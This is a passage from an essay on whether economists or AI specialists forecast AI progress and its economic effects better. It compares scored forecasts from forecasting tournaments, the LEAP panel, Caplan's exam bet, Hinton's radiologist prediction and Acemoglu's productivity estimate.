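where d is the difference between the two growth rates. A Soviet advantage of 3 percentage points a year gives 23 years, and an advantage of 2 points gives about 35, which come close to Samuelson's two dates. By the 1980 edition the dates had moved to 2002 and 2012. Nineteen years had passed, and the Soviet Union was still more than twenty years from overtaking. It broke up in 1991.

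Levy and Peart trace the mistake to a diagram that Samuelson and another textbook author, Campbell McConnell, relied on. It shows a country choosing between goods to consume now and investment for the future. In this model, a country that invests more grows faster, and the Soviet Union invested a great deal. But the diagram assumes that an economy makes full use of its resources, and the Soviet economy wasted them on a huge scale. Two other textbook authors, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, were politically to the left of Samuelson but wrote more cautiously about Soviet growth. Levy and Peart think the two were more cautious because they trusted simple theory less and paid more attention to how Soviet institutions worked.

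Horton is therefore largely right about some eminent economists, though not about the whole profession. His comparison with the John Birch Society is weaker. Levy and Peart studied textbooks and did not score forecasts by anti-communists. Members of the society thought badly of the Soviet system, but their founder believed that communists had infiltrated much of the American government, and they worried more about a communist victory than they looked forward to a Soviet collapse. People who always expect the worst of a country will seem to have been right if it collapses, but that tells us little about their judgement.

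Samuelson overestimated Soviet growth because he assumed that heavy investment would keep producing more output, so the Soviet case does not show that economists are too sceptical about rapid growth. Models of explosive growth after AGI also depend on heavy investment, in chips, robots and power stations. Defenders of these models can reply that AI workers would be added to market economies, which use capital better than Soviet planners did. They would still need to explain how an economy investing in AI as fast as it could would avoid similar waste.

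### What an expert can take along

Adjacent experts may contribute facts, models or habits of judgement, and the evidence for each is different.

Facts seem to be the safest thing for neighbouring experts to contribute, if they bear on the exact question. The nuclear specialists had an advantage because they knew about particular countries, and Grossmann's teams did better when they knew the topic. Knowing a neighbouring topic helped much less. An economist who knows how fast firms adopted computers can help assess the part of a takeoff claim about diffusion, but this knowledge doesn't make her a better judge of when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

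Models carry over when the new problem has the same structure as the old one, and they do harm when people miss a difference in structure. The equation for the time to catch up works for any two economies, and Samuelson did the arithmetic correctly, but his forecast was wrong because the Soviet growth rates did not continue. A growth model applied to AGI has the same weakness, whatever answer it gives. The safest way to use one is to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, as Erdil and Besiroglu did with the elasticity of substitution, and then ask people who know the technology whether those assumptions are likely to hold.

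General habits of judgement probably carry over best between fields, as long as they are in fact general. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run. The best forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the others, but they were also more open-minded and revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams helped too. These findings are consistent with the research on far transfer, because tournament questions on different subjects still had common elements, such as a deadline and a probability.

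One such habit concerns risks that build up over time. If the chance of an event is f in each year, and the years are independent, its chance within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within forty years is then about 70% (1 − 0.97^40), not the 120% that comes from adding up the yearly chances. The same rule applies to floods, so an actuary would get this right without knowing anything about AI.

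Other habits look general but come from experience in one field. Cunningham says he usually irritates people in discussions of politics or technology by telling them "this too will pass" and finding a historical parallel. This has served him well on most subjects, and he would like to say it about AGI, but he does not think he can. Horton expects AI to be great for workers and consumers, partly because past technologies nearly always were. Economists have good reasons for this habit, but those reasons are facts about past technologies, so the habit is reliable for AGI only to the extent that AGI resembles them.

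### Questions without precedent

Most evidence about forecasters comes from questions that could be scored within a few years, and on most of them little changed. In Tetlock's long-range study, 65% of all the probabilities were zero. Scores on such questions can hide an inability to foresee rare events. Suppose only two of 100 questions end in a dramatic change. A forecaster who gives every change a probability of zero scores 0.02 on average, where lower is better. Another, who gives 60% to the two changes that happen and 20% to the 98 that don't, scores about 0.04. The first has the better score, although only the second gave any warning. If the two changes were wars, a government might reasonably prefer the second. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore a much weaker reason to trust someone's forecasts about AGI than their forecasts of ordinary years.

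Records of longer-range forecasts would help, but there are few good ones. When Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more, it learned little about their accuracy. Many were too vague to score, the information needed to check others was hard to find, and the forecasters had rarely said how confident they were.

AI specialists have the same difficulty, since none of them has watched a series of economies go through a takeoff and learned the signs. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper with structural damage they did not expect. The firefighters had real experience of ordinary fires, but they could not use it to predict how that building would behave. The best sign of skill in such a case may be noticing that the situation is abnormal and ceasing to rely on routine. Klein has seen experienced people do this. An economist who says that growth models may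 not apply after AGI is doing it too, and so is an AI researcher who admits to having no idea how a hospital would respond.

A single event can also change who looks like an expert. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the old nuclear forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, which the researchers considered moderately plausible, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

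## Who has forecast AI well so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of what follows AGI, but people have made hundreds of smaller predictions about AI, and some can now be checked. Most are about benchmark scores. Far fewer are about jobs or productivity, where economists rather than AI researchers are the specialists.

### A tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and superforecasters, who have verified records of unusually accurate forecasts on many subjects. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, but on AI the participants mostly could not. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance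 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 169 participants' forecasts. Four of the answers concern AI benchmarks or competitions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

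| Outcome | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

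Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every question. The experts gave AI less than a one in eleven chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad so soon, and the superforecasters gave it less than one in forty.

How much better the experts did than the superforecasters depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the experts would have given all four results together a 0.2% chance and the superforecasters 0.003%. That would make the experts look about 65 times better. But the same improvements in language models raised all these scores, so anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to get all four questions wrong. If the four results amount to one event, the experts did only about two and a half times better, which is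 much weaker evidence of superior judgement.

The experts may also have benefited from a general tendency to expect progress. On the tournament's green technology questions, they again expected faster progress than superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. People who choose to work on a technology may be more hopeful about it, and in AI the hopeful forecasts happened to be closer.

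Across all 38 questions, experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant could not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The institute notes that such rules do well when most questions concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. On the AI benchmarks, however, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

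The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term fears to take seriously, but participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the dangers, including the danger that AI would destroy humanity.

Forecasters also underestimated AI in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters regularly predicted too little progress on benchmarks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). On the MATH benchmark, the actual score was at the extreme upper end of the range they had thought possible.

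### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute began a larger project, known as LEAP, in June 2025. It recruited 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, to answer a new set of questions each month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy.

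In a late-2025 survey, experts forecast how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

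The comparison is inexact, partly because the problems change over time. GPT-5.2's score came from the set for the third quarter of 2025, so a later model could score lower if a new set is harder. The institute will still judge the forecast against a result of at least 33%. A reader of the institute's post also noted that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

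A forecast of 14% means about two problems out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 only about once in twenty attempts. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the best score among the many models companies release will tend to include some luck. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but a difference of three problems is too small to show by how much.

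The panel has also forecast time horizons, a measure that the testing organisation METR uses. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The panel had to predict the figure for the end of the year.

The median forecasts were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median was 18 minutes longer, so it will prove too low unless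 progress almost stops. Their accuracy depends on what METR measures by the end of December.

Experienced AI forecasters have made the same mistake with much more information. Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI forecasting for years and works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. She says in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast for time horizons at 50% success already looked clearly too conservative. She also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal, but when she checked, the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed. This suggests that even a fairly specific forecast can be hard to score.

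FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, presents a similar difficulty. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 75% of its three easier tiers by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. But in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. In September OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had solved 98% of the corrected fourth tier, the hardest. AI can probably solve at least 75% of the easier tiers too, in which case the median forecast for 2030 was about four years too slow.

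Superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts have. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology like electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. Their habit of revising forecasts may have helped them catch up after 2022, though nobody will know for some years whether the new forecasts are better.

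### No separate score for economists

None of these scores shows whether economists forecast AI worse than AI specialists do. The tournament's published comparison covers experts on each subject and superforecasters, but does not separate out economists. The institute plans to score LEAP's economists separately from its computer scientists and industry staff, but does not appear to have published those scores by October 2026.

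The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that forecasts hardly differed between types of expert. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. On questions such as how much electricity AI will use or how well it will do mathematics, the economists were not systematically more sceptical or more hopeful than the computer scientists.

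This limits what separate scores could show, because groups that give nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores whatever happens. The similarity also casts doubt on the idea that economists as a profession cannot see what AI can do, at least for economists prominent enough to join the panel and willing to spend most of an hour on each survey. Tamay Besiroglu described a wide gap between economists and AI researchers, but that gap concerns what the economy would do after AGI, which few LEAP questions cover.

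### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

A group with much more dramatic expectations of AI forecast benchmark results more accurately. At the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the year's progress, and 421 people did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience of AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

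The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the predicted rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower is an underestimate.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Predicted rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
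| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about 890% |

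On four of the five benchmarks, the forecasters predicted between about half and all of the actual rise. Their two forecasts about the wider world were worse. They expected too little revenue and far too much public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure. But even if they had known the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and had tripled it, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

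They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Forecasting this required some knowledge of laboratory biology as well as AI. But Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts, as well as superforecasters, badly underestimated how much AI could help.

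Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes sense, because people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, who thinks explosive growth is quite possible, has also argued that AGI is several decades away. He could make the same predictions for every row of the table as a forecaster who expects AGI in five years.

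### Caplan's exam bet

The best-known bet between an economist and an AI researcher was about an economics exam. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, and it earned a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "a mass hysteria". He thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and then disappoint, and saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

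Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and he and Caplan settled the terms of a bet in early 2023. Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI by 30 January 2029, and Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five.

Three months later, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported that it had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He suspected at first that the model had been trained on his earlier post, which contained the questions and answers, but knowledgeable friends assured him that its training data were no newer than ChatGPT's. He then tried an exam he had written that autumn for a different course, so the model had no earlier copy of the questions to learn from. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* records a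 score of 74 out of 90, the best in the class.

The bet does not formally end until 2029. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, marked GPT-4's answers to the first exam himself and also gave it an A, though he was not yet sure that it was good enough to win the bet. But Caplan had expected AI to keep failing for six years, and it passed in three months. He knew his exam better than anyone, so lack of expertise in economics cannot explain his mistake. He used a reference class of overhyped technologies to predict what one particular technology would learn to do. To his credit, he published the embarrassing results and changed his mind.

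Another economics professor had evidence for the opposite conclusion at about the same time. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, GPT-4 scored four out of 90 on questions from final exams at the University of Rochester. The older ChatGPT had scored zero. Someone who read only one of these professors would get a misleading idea of how good GPT-4 was at economics. The Rochester result is also a poor guide to later models, since it describes one system at one moment.

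### Radiologists and other workers

AI specialists have also made a well-known failed forecast about employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that within five years AI would read scans better than they did, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. American hospitals have struggled to find enough of them, and the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest, employed over 50% more in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

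Hinton's defence is partly fair. AI has become very good at finding many kinds of abnormality in scans, the part of the prediction that drew on his expertise. But advice about training depends on how many radiologists hospitals will want. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, discuss results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for what they report. If scans become quicker to read, hospitals may order more of them. A labour economist or a hospital manager would probably have asked about these things, but Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gave him no particular reason to.

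The heads of AI companies have since made broader predictions about jobs, most of which nobody can score yet. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment came nowhere close to that in the first year, but the five years don't end until May 2030. Elon Musk went further in August 2025, when he called someone else's estimate that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 "about right". In December 2024 he had written that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but nobody can mark him right or wrong because he gave no probability and no test.

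The median LEAP expert disagreed with both executives and expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on its earlier trend. Early evidence is closer to this forecast than to mass unemployment. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found small effects on overall employment, and one that linked AI to a marked fall in entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations. At the fifteen largest technology companies, only about 7% of new hires in late 2025 had a year's experience or less, down from 15% in 2023. Some LEAP panellists attributed this to AI and others to the wider economy. An executive who predicted only that young people would find it harder to get a first job in software could reasonably claim to be right so far.

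### Acemoglu's estimate so far

The comparable forecast from economists is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71% over ten years. This is hard to test because the predicted effect is so small. It implies a total gain of less than 0.2% by the end of 2026, while productivity growth can easily change by a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody could tell from the official figures for 2025 and 2026 whether AI's effect was that small or five times larger.

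Some figures for 2025 seem to contradict Acemoglu. According to Murphy and colleagues, the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of that year to categories related to AI, and thought that, after other adjustments, the AI boom accounted for roughly half of economic growth. But this was mostly spending on computers, software and data centres, which adds to capital, whereas Acemoglu's forecast was about TFP. An economy can invest heavily in data centres before anyone knows whether they make its workers more productive.

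Acemoglu's assumption about how widely people would use AI already looks low. He expected firms to automate 4.6% of tasks profitably within ten years. By November 2024, AI was assisting with roughly 4.1% of American working hours, according to the estimate the LEAP organisers use, and the median expert expected 18% by 2030. If AI saved as much in that 18% of hours as Acemoglu assumed it would for each task, his method would give a productivity gain of about 2.8%, four times his figure. That may be too high, because an hour counts as assisted even if someone only asks a chatbot one question. Even so, a gain of 2.8% over a decade is far from explosive growth.

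Revenue is another indicator of whether Acemoglu's estimate is right. In an economy of about $30 trillion, a gain of 0.71% is worth some $210 billion a year. The three AI companies in the 2025 survey had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of that year, and Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Customers presumably think AI is worth at least what they pay for it, but many of them are outside the United States, and their payments have to be subtracted from any gain in productivity. The estimate has not failed yet, but if spending keeps growing this fast for another two or three years, it will be hard to defend unless a very large number of customers are disappointed or there is some other explanation.

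### Whether experts err more outside their own field

AI specialists seem to make worse forecasts outside their field, though the evidence is thin. AI Digest's readers forecast most benchmarks more accurately than revenue or public opinion, and Hinton was more accurate about images than about jobs. But only two of the survey's questions about the wider world had numerical answers, and people remember Hinton's remark about jobs because it was wrong. Nobody has collected and scored all the employment forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016. AI specialists have also made large errors on their own subject, as the Olympiad question shows. They have mostly underestimated capabilities, and they have both overestimated and underestimated social effects.

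The comparison is not yet possible for economists. Caplan's mistake was outside his field, but it is one mistake by one economist, and LEAP's economists make forecasts of AI progress much like those of its computer scientists. Economists ought to have an advantage in forecasting economic effects, but nobody can yet check the most important of those forecasts, such as the ones for growth in 2030 and 2050 in Karger and colleagues' survey.

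A good record on benchmarks would not settle who is right about AGI, partly because forecasters disagree on what would count as AGI. In the 2022 tournament, Nick Bostrom was to judge whether it existed by 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance that he would say it did, and the superforecasters 1%. LEAP instead asks when most of its panellists will agree that a commercial system outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert's answer is 2050, assuming it happens this century, and the median superforecaster's is 2047. These forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect AGI earlier than they do. How much earlier depends on whether benchmarks measure the skills that AI still lacks.

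*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The proposal does not include economists. Adding them, along with questions about hiring, prices and productivity as well as benchmarks, would test economists and machine learning researchers on each other's subjects within a couple of years.
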